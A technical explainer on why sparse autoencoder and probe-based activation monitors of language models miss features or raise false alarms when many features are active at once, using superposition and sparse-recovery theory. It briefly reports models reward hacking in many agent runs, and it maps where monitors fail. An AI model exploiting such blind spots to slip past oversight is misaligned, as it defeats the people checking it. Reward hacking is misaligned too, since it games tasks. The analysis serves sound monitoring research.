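# How sparse autoencoder monitors fail when too many features are active at once

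## Sparse autoencoders, feature-based monitors and two meanings of density

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active features. Researchers build SAEs mainly to interpret language models, but the features can also be used for monitoring. For example, if one feature is active whenever the model processes somebody's home address, a program called a feature-based monitor can raise an alarm when that feature activates. The monitor relies on the SAE's assumption that only a few features are active at a time. When many are active at once, their contributions interfere with each other, and the monitor can miss a feature that is present or report one that is absent.

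### Activations as sums of directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has an activation vector, a list of $d$ numbers that encodes what the model has computed there so far. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, $d$ is 4,096. The individual numbers are usually hard to interpret, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

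Most interpretability work therefore looks for meaning in directions. On the account that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out, each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $w_i$ in activation space, and the activation vector is a weighted sum:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, with $f_i = 0$ when the feature is absent. A feature might be "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

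This is a hypothesis about networks, and it relies on a loosely defined term, "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with one they admitted was slightly circular, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Researchers can count the features in a synthetic experiment because they choose them, but nobody has the true list for a trained language model, so any count of the features active in a real activation is an estimate made with some tool.

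### Why superposition needs sparsity

A space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$ for any fixed tolerance. A network that tolerates small overlaps between features can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and the overlaps cause features to interfere with one another.

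Suppose a monitor measures feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation with some readout direction $v_i$. In a survey of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the result into three parts:

$$v_i \cdot h = \underbrace{(v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{cross-talk}} + \underbrace{v_i \cdot \xi}_{\text{residual}}$$

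The residual $\xi$ is the part of the activation that the sum of features leaves out. The middle term, the cross-talk, has one entry for each other feature. An entry is zero when its feature is off, however badly the two directions overlap. The cross-talk therefore has two or three nonzero entries when three features are on, and about three hundred when three hundred are on.

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off by training small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions, varying how often the features were zero. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

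Shi and colleagues describe an even smaller case that can be solved by hand. They store two features, each either 0 or 1, in opposite directions along a single dimension, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. $h$ is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. When both are on, $h$ is zero and the decoder outputs 0 for both. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, both are on for a share $p^2$ of inputs, and the decoder explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance. That fraction is 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, 0.89 at $p = 0.1$ and 0 at $p = 0.5$.

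So when features are rare, the average score is excellent even though both readings are wrong every time both features are on. An average over ordinary text can completely hide this kind of failure, which is a problem if the monitor is meant to catch unusual inputs.

### The autoencoder

In a trained model the directions $w_i$ are unknown, and an SAE estimates them from unlabelled activations. It has $m$ latents, the entries of its code, with $m$ usually several times larger than $d$. The encoder computes the code $z$ and the decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

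$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary: one direction per latent, each a candidate for a true feature direction. In the original recipe, training adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors to minimise, over a large sample of activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

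The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE trades for sparsity. Without some sparsity constraint, the problem has no unique solution, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same vector in infinitely many ways. The number of nonzero latents on an input is called L0.

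SAE designs differ mostly in $\sigma$, the rule that turns the raw scores $W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}$ (the pre-activations) into a code. Four rules in the survey by Shi and colleagues matter here:

- ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a pre-activation, at its full value, only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest pre-activations of each vector and sets the rest to zero.
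- BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of vectors, so $K$ becomes an average and one vector can use more latents than another.

ReLU relies on the $\lambda$ term for sparsity, TopK and BatchTopK fix the number of active latents directly, and JumpReLU training penalises L0. All four encode in one step, applying a linear map and then a thresholding rule. None of them subtracts the contribution of the features it has already found and then encodes the remainder.

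A latent does not necessarily correspond to a feature of the network. Two latents may represent the same feature, and some never fire. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were live. They caution that such widths describe the fitted dictionary, not the number of features in the model.

### From latents to an alarm

To build a monitor, an engineer first picks latents that fire on examples of the thing to detect. The simplest monitor uses a single latent $j$ and a threshold $\tau$. Since the encoder runs separately at every token position $t$, the engineer also needs a rule for combining the readings over a whole text. A common choice is to take the largest one, so that the monitor raises an alarm when

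$$\max_t z_j(t) > \tau$$

A monitor can also average over positions or use a learned weighting that counts some tokens more than others. A more elaborate monitor feeds many latents into a trained classifier, and one of the first to go into production worked this way. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that the interpretability company built with the Japanese technology group Rakuten to find personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agent. The system runs a copy of Llama 3.1 8B beside the main model and passes each token's activation after layer 12 through a BatchTopK encoder with 32,768 latents. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then labels the token as a personal name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Like most monitors on SAE latents, the system doesn't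 use the decoder after training, so training the SAE to reconstruct activations well helps the monitor only indirectly, through the latents that result.

A monitor can miss a text that contains the feature or raise a false alarm on one that doesn't. Raising $\tau$ reduces false alarms but increases misses. Misses mattered most to Rakuten because each one let personal data through, so Goodfire judged its methods first by recall, the share of true cases they found. When false alarms are the main concern, engineers often fix the false-alarm rate in advance. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) scores text from 0 to 1 with a classifier on the activations and sets the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data.

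That procedure controls the error rate for the mix of inputs in the validation set, but it offers no guarantee for inputs with much more cross-talk. In one toy geometry, Shi and colleagues place three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and read each with a dot product followed by a ReLU. One feature alone at strength 1 gives a reading of 1. If a second feature is active at the same strength, both readings fall to 0.5. If all three are active, the directions cancel and leave an activation of zero, which no decoder can distinguish from an empty input. A monitor with $\tau = 0.6$ would therefore catch a feature that is active alone but miss it when one or both of the others are active at the same strength.

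Overlaps can also push a reading up. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and a feature at strength 1 adds about 0.31 to its neighbour's reading. One such active neighbour is not enough to trigger a monitor with $\tau = 0.6$, but two raise the reading to 0.62 and trigger it even though the monitored feature is absent. These are tiny examples. In thousands of dimensions the individual overlaps are much smaller, but many more features contribute them.

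### Input density and firing frequency

The word "dense" has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about monitors. An SAE's output on a large body of text can be arranged as a table with one row per token position and one column per latent. "Dense" can describe a row with many nonzero entries, meaning that many latents are active in one activation vector, or a column with many nonzero entries, meaning that one latent fires often.

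Input density is the number $k$ of features active in a single activation vector, and a dense input is one with an unusually large $k$. Firing frequency is the share of inputs on which a given latent is active. When interpretability researchers call a latent "dense", they usually mean that it has a high firing frequency. Such a latent can fire on a vector where almost nothing else is active, and an input can be extremely dense even though every one of its active features is rare.

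The mean L0 of an SAE equals the sum of the firing frequencies of all its latents, so 32,768 latents that each fire on 0.2% of tokens give a mean L0 of about 66. The mean is a poor guide to the most crowded rows. Suppose a model has 100,000 features, each active with probability 0.001. If they switched on independently, the number active, $k$, would average 100 and would seldom leave the range from 80 to 120. Properties of real text tend to occur together (a French legal contract involves French, law, formality, dates and names), so $k$ should vary more than independence implies, though how much more has to be measured.

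Toy experiments usually give every feature the same activation probability, so changing it affects both how often each feature is active and how many are active at once. In the five-feature network, moving from 80% to 90% zeros made each feature rarer and cut the average number active at once from 1 to 0.5. Shi and colleagues separate the two, using $p$ for the probability that a feature is active and $k$ for the limit on how many are active together.

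L0 counts the latents that the encoder switches on, so it doesn't directly measure $k$, the number of features in the activation. A TopK encoder with $K = 64$ switches on at most 64 latents, whether the activation contains ten features or a thousand.

A prompt's length does not determine its density. A prompt of 10,000 tokens produces 10,000 activation vectors at a given layer, each with its own $k$, and all of them may be sparse. However, later positions draw on earlier ones through attention, so a long and varied prompt might produce some vectors with many active features.

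Long texts also cause problems for monitors that are unrelated to density. Under the maximum rule, every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If a latent wrongly crosses the threshold on one token in a thousand, and the errors are independent, it will trigger a false alarm on 63% of harmless 1,000-token texts. In the Rakuten work, Goodfire encountered a different effect of length. Activation vectors tend to have larger norms in longer contexts, which can disrupt a classifier, and the team limited this by processing text in chunks of 128 tokens. An experiment that varies only prompt length could detect either of these effects without showing whether density matters.

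### Which monitors are in use in late 2026

Monitoring activations has become more urgent over the past year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic argues that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which weakens any monitor that reads only the output, and calls for better "white-box" monitoring of activations. Activation monitors also add little cost because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas using a second language model to check every exchange can double the bill.

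Most of the activation monitors that companies describe are supervised probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict one property directly from the activation vector, without a dictionary. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of its internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) also uses probes. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task through a loophole instead of doing the task, and Goodfire found it in 50 to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three agent benchmarks. Its probes use a difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation on examples with the behaviour minus the average on examples without it. Goodfire reports that these probes catch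 cases missed by language models that monitor the written reasoning.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) builds a similar direction, mainly to steer a model, but also uses it as a monitor by taking a reading at each token. The readings vary most just before the model mentions or carries out a hack. If that pattern holds up, the rule for combining token readings deserves more thought than it usually gets, since a plain average would hide this variation.

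SAE latents play a smaller role in production monitoring. The clearest example is the Rakuten system, which Goodfire called the first known use of SAEs as a guardrail in a company's language-model product. Contrary to most earlier comparisons, its SAE-based classifier handled the shift from synthetic training text to real messages better than probes on raw activations did.

Researchers are also studying other ways to read activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses a model's own neurons as detectors, with no extra training. These detectors generally beat keyword search at finding harmful text but usually do worse than classifiers trained on labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that turns an activation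 into a written description. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) presents an improved "lens" that uses a single linear map at each layer to read out a model's intermediate concepts.

A linear probe used without an SAE is still subject to interference, because it also takes a dot product with the activation vector and so has the same cross-talk term. Training on labelled examples can tilt the probe's direction away from features that often appear in those examples. But it does not reward avoiding features that the examples lack, or limiting the combined effect of hundreds of small overlaps.

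## How many active features any decoder could recover

Reading features with a dot product and a threshold is crude, and a better method could handle more cross-talk. But every method has a limit, because different sets of active features can produce exactly the same activation vector.

To find that limit, assume the true feature directions are known. Let $W$ be the dictionary whose columns are $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and let $f$ be the list of feature strengths, so that $h = Wf$. In sparse-recovery theory, a decoder is any procedure that works out $f$ from $h$ and $W$. In an SAE, the encoder does this, not the decoder. We call $f$ $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero.

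### Dark red and salmon

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example with three features and two dimensions. A colour is a mixture of red, green and blue, each in an amount between 0 and 1. The three features have the same directions as in Shi and colleagues' toy geometry, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_{\text{red}} = (1, 0), \quad w_{\text{green}} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_{\text{blue}} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

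Dark red has amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and lands at the point (1/3, 0). Salmon has amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3). Its green and blue parts cancel vertically and together subtract 2/3 from the horizontal coordinate, so salmon also lands at (1/3, 0). A monitor for blue must produce the same output for both colours, so it will be wrong for one of them. More training cannot fix this, because the two colours have identical activations.

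The ambiguity disappears if at most two colours may be active. The three directions add up to zero, so two different codes share an activation only if one equals the other plus the same amount of red, green and blue. The brighter code then has all three colours active, which the rule forbids. However, salmon and white no longer have a code.

This argument relies on the amounts being nonnegative. If they could be negative, red at strength 1 would have the same activation as green and blue both at strength −1, and a decoder could reliably recover only one active colour. SAE latents are normally nonnegative, so most of the general theory, which allows both signs, slightly underestimates how many active features a decoder could recover.

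### Spark

The general version of this argument uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*). Columns are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals the zero vector. The three colours have spark 3.

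Suppose two different $k$-sparse codes $f$ and $f'$ produce the same activation. Then $W(f - f') = 0$, so the columns of $W$ that correspond to nonzero entries of $f - f'$ are linearly dependent, and the number of these columns is at least the spark. But each code has at most $k$ nonzero entries, so the two can differ in at most $2k$ places. If the spark is above $2k$, two different $k$-sparse codes therefore cannot produce the same activation.

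The condition is also necessary. If the spark is $2k$ or less, some set of at most $2k$ columns has a weighted sum of zero. Split that set into two groups of at most $k$ and move one group to the other side of the equation. The result is two different $k$-sparse codes with the same activation. So every $k$-sparse code is the only one for its activation exactly when

$$\text{spark}(W) > 2k$$

Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most $d+1$. A dictionary with independent Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability 1. In principle, then, $d$ dimensions are enough to recover any set of up to $d/2$ active features, however large $n$ is.

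That limit applies to the worst case, where the strengths happen to let another code, at least as sparse, produce the same activation. In a Gaussian dictionary, for almost every choice of strengths, the true code remains the sparsest explanation of its activation until $k$ reaches $d$.

The obvious way to find the sparsest code is to try every possible set of columns, but there are more than $10^{323}$ ways to choose 100 features from 65,536. Bruckstein and colleagues explain that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Computing the spark of a given dictionary is at least as hard.

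### Coherence and restricted isometry

Coherence is much easier to compute. For unit-length directions it is the largest absolute overlap between any two of them:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j|$$

Take any $s$ columns and write down all their dot products in an $s \times s$ table. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are at most $\mu$ in size. If $(s-1)\mu < 1$, each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row, which makes the table invertible and the columns independent. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and every $k$-sparse code is unique if

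$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

The same condition guarantees that some fast decoders find the code. One is orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the column that best matches the activation, refits the strengths of all the columns picked so far, subtracts their contribution, and repeats on what remains. Tropp's *Greed is Good* showed that orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit, described below, recover every sufficiently sparse code when the overlaps are small.

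Coherence gives a very cautious answer, because it treats every pair of columns as if it were the worst pair and assumes that all the overlaps add up in the same direction. No dictionary can make it small enough to be generous, either. The Welch–Rankin bound, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues use, is

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the right-hand side is close to $1/\sqrt d$, so the coherence guarantee covers at most about $\sqrt d / 2$ active features, even for an ideal dictionary.

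The restricted isometry property gets much further by looking at whole groups of columns. A dictionary has this property at order $s$, with constant $\delta$, if every $s$-sparse vector $v$ satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\lVert v \rVert_2^2 \;\leq\; \lVert Wv \rVert_2^2 \;\leq\; (1+\delta)\lVert v \rVert_2^2$$

$W$ therefore roughly preserves the length of every $s$-sparse vector. The useful order is $s = 2k$, since the difference between two $k$-sparse codes has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If $\delta$ is below 1, $W$ cannot map a nonzero difference to zero, so different codes produce different activations. If $\delta$ is small enough, basis pursuit is also certain to find the right code.

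Random Gaussian dictionaries have the property with high probability once $d$ exceeds a constant times $k \ln(n/k)$. Nobody has a practical way to check whether a particular dictionary, such as the decoder of a trained SAE, has it. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, notes that certifying the property is NP-hard. He proves related guarantees for SAEs whose decoder columns are mostly zeros, but presents them as motivation for the design and warns against reading them as certificates for the SAEs he trained.

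### Basis pursuit

Basis pursuit avoids the exhaustive search by replacing the number of active features with the sum of their absolute strengths:

$$\min_f \lVert f \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wf = h$$

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. It tends to produce sparse codes because the set of codes with a given $\ell_1$ norm has corners and edges, where most entries are zero. The original SAE recipe uses the same $\ell_1$ penalty in training, but basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation.

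The main theorem dates from the mid-2000s. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, restate it for language models: there are dictionaries for which basis pursuit recovers every $k$-sparse code exactly, with a number of dimensions that grows only as

$$d = O\!\left(k \ln \frac{n}{k}\right)$$

Intuitively, the logarithm appears because specifying which $k$ of $n$ features are active takes roughly $k \log_2(n/k)$ bits, plus a smaller term proportional to $k$, and the activation has to carry that information in its $d$ coordinates. So the required $d$ grows only logarithmically as features are added to the dictionary, but almost in proportion to the number active at once. Garg and colleagues also show that a purely linear readout needs $d$ to grow almost as $k^2$.

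### The phase transition

The theorem leaves the constant open, and for a monitor the constant matters. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, worked it out for Gaussian dictionaries. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, basis pursuit recovers a typical $k$-sparse code if

$$d > 2k \ln(n/d)$$

and fails on a typical one if $d$ is noticeably smaller. Recovering every $k$-sparse code, including the most awkward, takes about $e \approx 2.7$ times as many dimensions in the limit.

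The result comes from how $W$ projects a solid from $n$ dimensions down to $d$. The solid is the set of codes with $\ell_1$ norm at most 1, a higher-dimensional version of the octahedron. Each set of active features, with a choice of signs, corresponds to one face of the solid. Basis pursuit recovers the codes on a face if that face is still on the surface after the projection, and fails if it ends up in the interior. "Typical" means that most faces stay on the surface, and "every" means that all of them do.

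The boundary is a curve, called the Donoho–Tanner phase transition, on a plot of $k/d$ against $d/n$. As the problem grows with both ratios fixed, the share of codes that basis pursuit recovers tends to 1 below the curve and 0 above it. With half as many dimensions as features, the curve is at $k/d = 0.385$, or 0.558 if the decoder restricts strengths to be nonnegative. The limits for recovering every code are lower, at 0.089 and 0.134.

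Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, later proved that such transitions occur in a wide class of problems, and showed how to locate them at finite size. Basis pursuit fails if some change to the true code leaves the activation the same without increasing the $\ell_1$ norm. The changes that leave the activation the same form a random subspace of dimension $n - d$. The changes that don't increase the norm form a cone, and the more features are active, the wider the cone. Amelunxen and colleagues assign the cone an effective dimension $D$ and prove that the subspace very probably misses it when $d$ is well above $D$, and very probably hits it when $d$ is well below. For basis pursuit,

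$$D = \min_{\tau \geq 0} \left\{ k(1+\tau^2) + (n-k)\, \mathbb{E}\big[(|g| - \tau)_+^2\big] \right\}$$

where $g$ is a standard normal variable and the subscript plus replaces negative values with zero. The transition takes place over a range of about $\sqrt n$ dimensions, so it gets relatively sharper as $n$ grows.

All of this theory assumes Gaussian dictionaries. To test whether that matters, Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, solved 2.9 million recovery problems using eight other kinds of random matrix. Some had entries of only 0 and 1, and some consisted of randomly chosen rows of a Fourier-type matrix. The transition was in almost the same place each time, and the small differences shrank as the problems grew. But the columns of every matrix they tried were close to independent of one another, and they point out that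 a matrix of all ones has no useful transition.

Just past the curve, basis pursuit still returns a code that reproduces the activation perfectly, but it is the wrong code, with a smaller $\ell_1$ norm than the true one. In a Gaussian dictionary, the wrong code will almost always have exactly $d$ active entries, because a wrong code with fewer would require a coincidence among the feature strengths. So with $d = 4{,}096$, a vector with 700 true features might come back with 4,096 active ones, and the problem wouldn't show up in the reconstruction error, which would be zero.

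Donoho and Tanner counted a trial as a success only if the recovered code was correct to six digits. A monitor just needs one reading to be on the right side of a threshold, so it might still detect a strong feature some way past the transition, even though the code as a whole is wrong.

### Noise

With the residual $\xi$ included, the activation is $h = Wf + \xi$. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) note in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that sparse recovery is generally unstable under noise. But they prove that if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary is incoherent, the error in the recovered code is at most a constant times the noise.

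The restricted isometry property shows where the constant comes from. Suppose $\xi$ has length at most $\varepsilon$, and a decoder finds a $k$-sparse code $f'$ that reproduces $h$ to within $\varepsilon$. The activations $Wf$ and $Wf'$ are then at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, and therefore

$$\lVert f - f' \rVert_2 \leq \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the constant at order $2k$. With $\delta = 0.5$ the error is at most $2.8\varepsilon$. With $\delta = 0.99$ the bound rises to $20\varepsilon$. Since $\delta$ can only grow with $k$, the guarantee gets weaker as more features become active, well before uniqueness fails.

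When there is noise, no decoder can reliably distinguish a feature whose strength is below the error from an absent one, so support recovery requires a minimum feature strength as well as a maximum $k$. In practice, the decoder allows an inexact match between $h$ and $Wf$ by minimising $\frac12\lVert h - Wf \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$.

Recovery from noisy data breaks down at a similar point. Donoho and Tanner describe simulations of forward stepwise regression, a greedy statistical method for choosing variables, on noisy data with 200 candidate variables. Its error rose abruptly close to the basis-pursuit curve, although the method has no obvious connection to the geometry.

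### A running example with 65,536 features

A model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B has $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions. If we assume 16 features for each dimension, it has $n = 65{,}536$ features.

A convenient rule of thumb puts the limit for a sparse decoder at

$$d = 2k \ln(n/k)$$

The constant 2 comes from experiments on random dictionaries. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that it fitted the transition in simulations with 50 to 200 features and at most 10 active. At $k = 400$, $n/k$ is 163.84, its logarithm is 5.10, and the right-hand side is 4,079. The right-hand side reaches 4,096 at $k = 402$, so the limit is about 400 active features, or 0.6% of the dictionary.

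That figure is sensitive to the constant. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say in their introduction that a nonlinear decoder needs about 920 dimensions for a million features with 100 active. That corresponds to a constant of 1; a constant of 2 would give about 1,840. In the running example, a constant of 1 would raise the limit from 400 active features to about 970. The total number of features matters less: with the constant at 2, increasing it from 65,536 to about a million lowers the limit from 400 to about 245.

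The rule also differs from Donoho and Tanner's formula, which has $n/d$ inside the logarithm where the rule has $n/k$. The effective dimension $D$ gives a more exact answer. It equals 4,096 at about 670 active features, or about 830 if the decoder uses the fact that strengths are nonnegative. These counts mark the centre of the transition from successful recovery to failure for noiseless Gaussian dictionaries, so the rule of thumb gives a somewhat low estimate. At this size, the theorem of Amelunxen and colleagues guarantees 99% success only up to about 330 active features, and 99% failure only above about 1,070, but the transition in their simulations was much more abrupt than the theorem requires.

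| Basis for the limit | Decoder | Which codes | Largest $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, random dictionary | Basis pursuit or matching pursuit | Every code | 5 |
| Coherence, best conceivable dictionary | Basis pursuit or matching pursuit | Every code | 33 |
| Rule of thumb, $d = 2k\ln(n/k)$ | Basis pursuit | Typical codes | About 400 |
| Noiseless transition, either sign | Basis pursuit | Typical codes | About 670 |
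| Spark, random dictionary | Exhaustive search | Every code | 2,048 |

The coherence rows are low because the guarantee depends on the largest overlap between any two directions, and a dictionary this size has about two billion pairs. In a random dictionary, a typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016, but the largest is about 0.1. Reaching the limit of 2,048 would require a search that no computer could carry out. For a decoder that someone could run, about 400 is a reasonable estimate, with some room for noise.

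### What the theory assumes

All of these limits assume that the decoder has the true dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat recovering a code with a known dictionary and recovering the dictionary from a sample of activations as separate problems. An SAE has to solve both. If the columns of its dictionary point in the wrong directions, even a perfect decoder will find a sparse code for the wrong features.

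The theory also assumes exact sparsity, with every inactive feature at zero. Bruckstein and colleagues note that real data seldom has many strict zeros. Suppose that every inactive feature in the running example has a strength of 0.01. If their directions are random, they add up to a residual of length about 2.6, which is larger than the contribution of a feature at strength 1. Most of this residual is harmless to any single reading because it is spread over 4,096 dimensions, so it typically shifts a dot product by only about 0.04. But the worst-case noise bound has to allow for the full length of 2.6.

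The last assumption is that the directions are well spread, as in a random dictionary. If one pair of features has an overlap of 0.9, the coherence guarantee for the whole dictionary falls to a single active feature, although a decoder may still recover most of the others easily. The estimate of 400 is less sensitive to a single such pair, but it assumes that the active features are a random selection from the dictionary. Features that occur together in text, such as those of the French legal contract, may well have similar directions, which would make them harder to separate than the same number chosen at random.

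## Why a one-step encoder fails at much lower density

The limit of about 400 active features assumes a decoder that estimates all the feature strengths together. A standard SAE encoder estimates each feature in one step, without removing the cross-talk from other active features. Even with the true dictionary, it begins to make mistakes at a few dozen active features. The exact number depends on whether it has to read one feature correctly or all of them, and on whether the active set is typical or the worst case.

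### How interference adds up

Suppose that the feature directions have unit length, that the encoder reads each feature with its own direction ($v_i = w_i$), and that there is no residual. If $S$ is the set of active features, the signal and cross-talk in the reading of feature $i$ simplify to

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + I_i, \qquad I_i = \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

Here $I_i$ is the cross-talk, or interference.

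If the directions are random, an overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is zero. Its variance is $1/d$, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all $d$ of them have the same average. The overlaps of $w_i$ with different features are independent, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(I_i) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} f_j^2$$

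With $k$ other features active at strength 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k/d}$. In the running example, where $\sqrt d = 64$, it is 0.16 for 100 active features and 0.31 for 400.

The square root appears because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If 100 overlaps of typical size all had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.6, which is more than the signal. The difference between the sum with cancellation, $\sqrt k/\sqrt d$, and the sum without it, $k/\sqrt d$, accounts for most of the disagreement between published limits.

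Since the variance depends on squared strengths, one feature at strength 10 causes as much interference as 100 features at strength 1. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact result for dictionaries with independent Gaussian entries. Given the activation $h$, the reading of an absent feature is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert h \rVert/\sqrt d$. If a model's directions were random, an engineer could therefore calculate the size of the interference from the norm of the activation, without counting features. Rescaling the activation to a fixed norm, as language models usually do between layers, would not help, because it shrinks the signal by the same factor as the interference (Vompa, 2026, *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*).

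### One monitored feature

A monitor on a single feature needs only one reading to be right. Put its threshold at one half, midway between the clean readings of an absent feature and of one present at strength 1. The monitor then misses the feature if the interference falls below −0.5, and raises a false alarm for an absent feature if the interference exceeds 0.5. The sum of many small overlaps is roughly normal, which gives these estimates for the running example, with every active feature at strength 1:

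| Active features | Standard deviation of the interference | Chance of missing the monitored feature | Absent features that read above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.11 | 1 in a million | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 45 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% | 770 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% | 3,600 |

The monitored feature gets harder to read only gradually, but the code as a whole deteriorates much faster because any of some 65,000 absent features could cross the threshold. With 400 features active, an encoder that used this threshold for every latent would switch on about 3,950 latents, of which only about 380 would be correct. Basis pursuit would usually still find all 400 active features.

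Suppose an engineer calibrates the threshold on vectors with 100 active features and sets it at about 0.48, so that 0.1% of them cause false alarms. On vectors with 400 active features, the same threshold gives an estimated false-alarm rate of 6%. Raising the threshold to about 0.97 would bring that rate back to 0.1%, but the monitor would then miss the feature 46% of the time.

A one-step encoder misses weak features more often. With the threshold at 0.5 and 99 other features active at strength 1, reducing the monitored feature's strength from 1 to 0.75 halves the interference needed to push it below the threshold, and the estimated miss rate rises from 0.07% to about 5%.

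### Reading every feature in a typical active set

To recover the whole support, the encoder has to keep every one of its 65,536 interference terms within bounds. The largest of $n$ normal variables is typically about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold of one half works if

$$\sqrt{2 \ln n}\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} < \frac12, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > 8k \ln n$$

Li and colleagues study threshold units that compute logical functions of several features, the simplest case being to read one feature. They prove that the boundary is sharp for Gaussian dictionaries and randomly chosen active sets. As $k$ and $n/k$ grow, the probability that every reading is correct tends to 1 if $d$ is any fixed percentage above the boundary, and to 0 if it is any fixed percentage below.

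In the running example, the boundary is at about 46 active features. The transition is still fairly gradual at this size. By the Gaussian estimate, the chance of a perfect code falls from about 92% at 46 active features to 37% at 59.

One half is not the best threshold, because absent features far outnumber present ones and so produce larger extremes. Moving the threshold up gives the absent features more room at the expense of the present ones. With the best choice, Li and colleagues find that the boundary becomes

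$$d = k\left(\sqrt{2 \ln k} + \sqrt{2 \ln (n-k)}\right)^2$$

This raises the estimate for the running example to about 70, with the threshold at about 0.62. But the best threshold depends on $k$, so an encoder with fixed biases cannot use the best one for every input.

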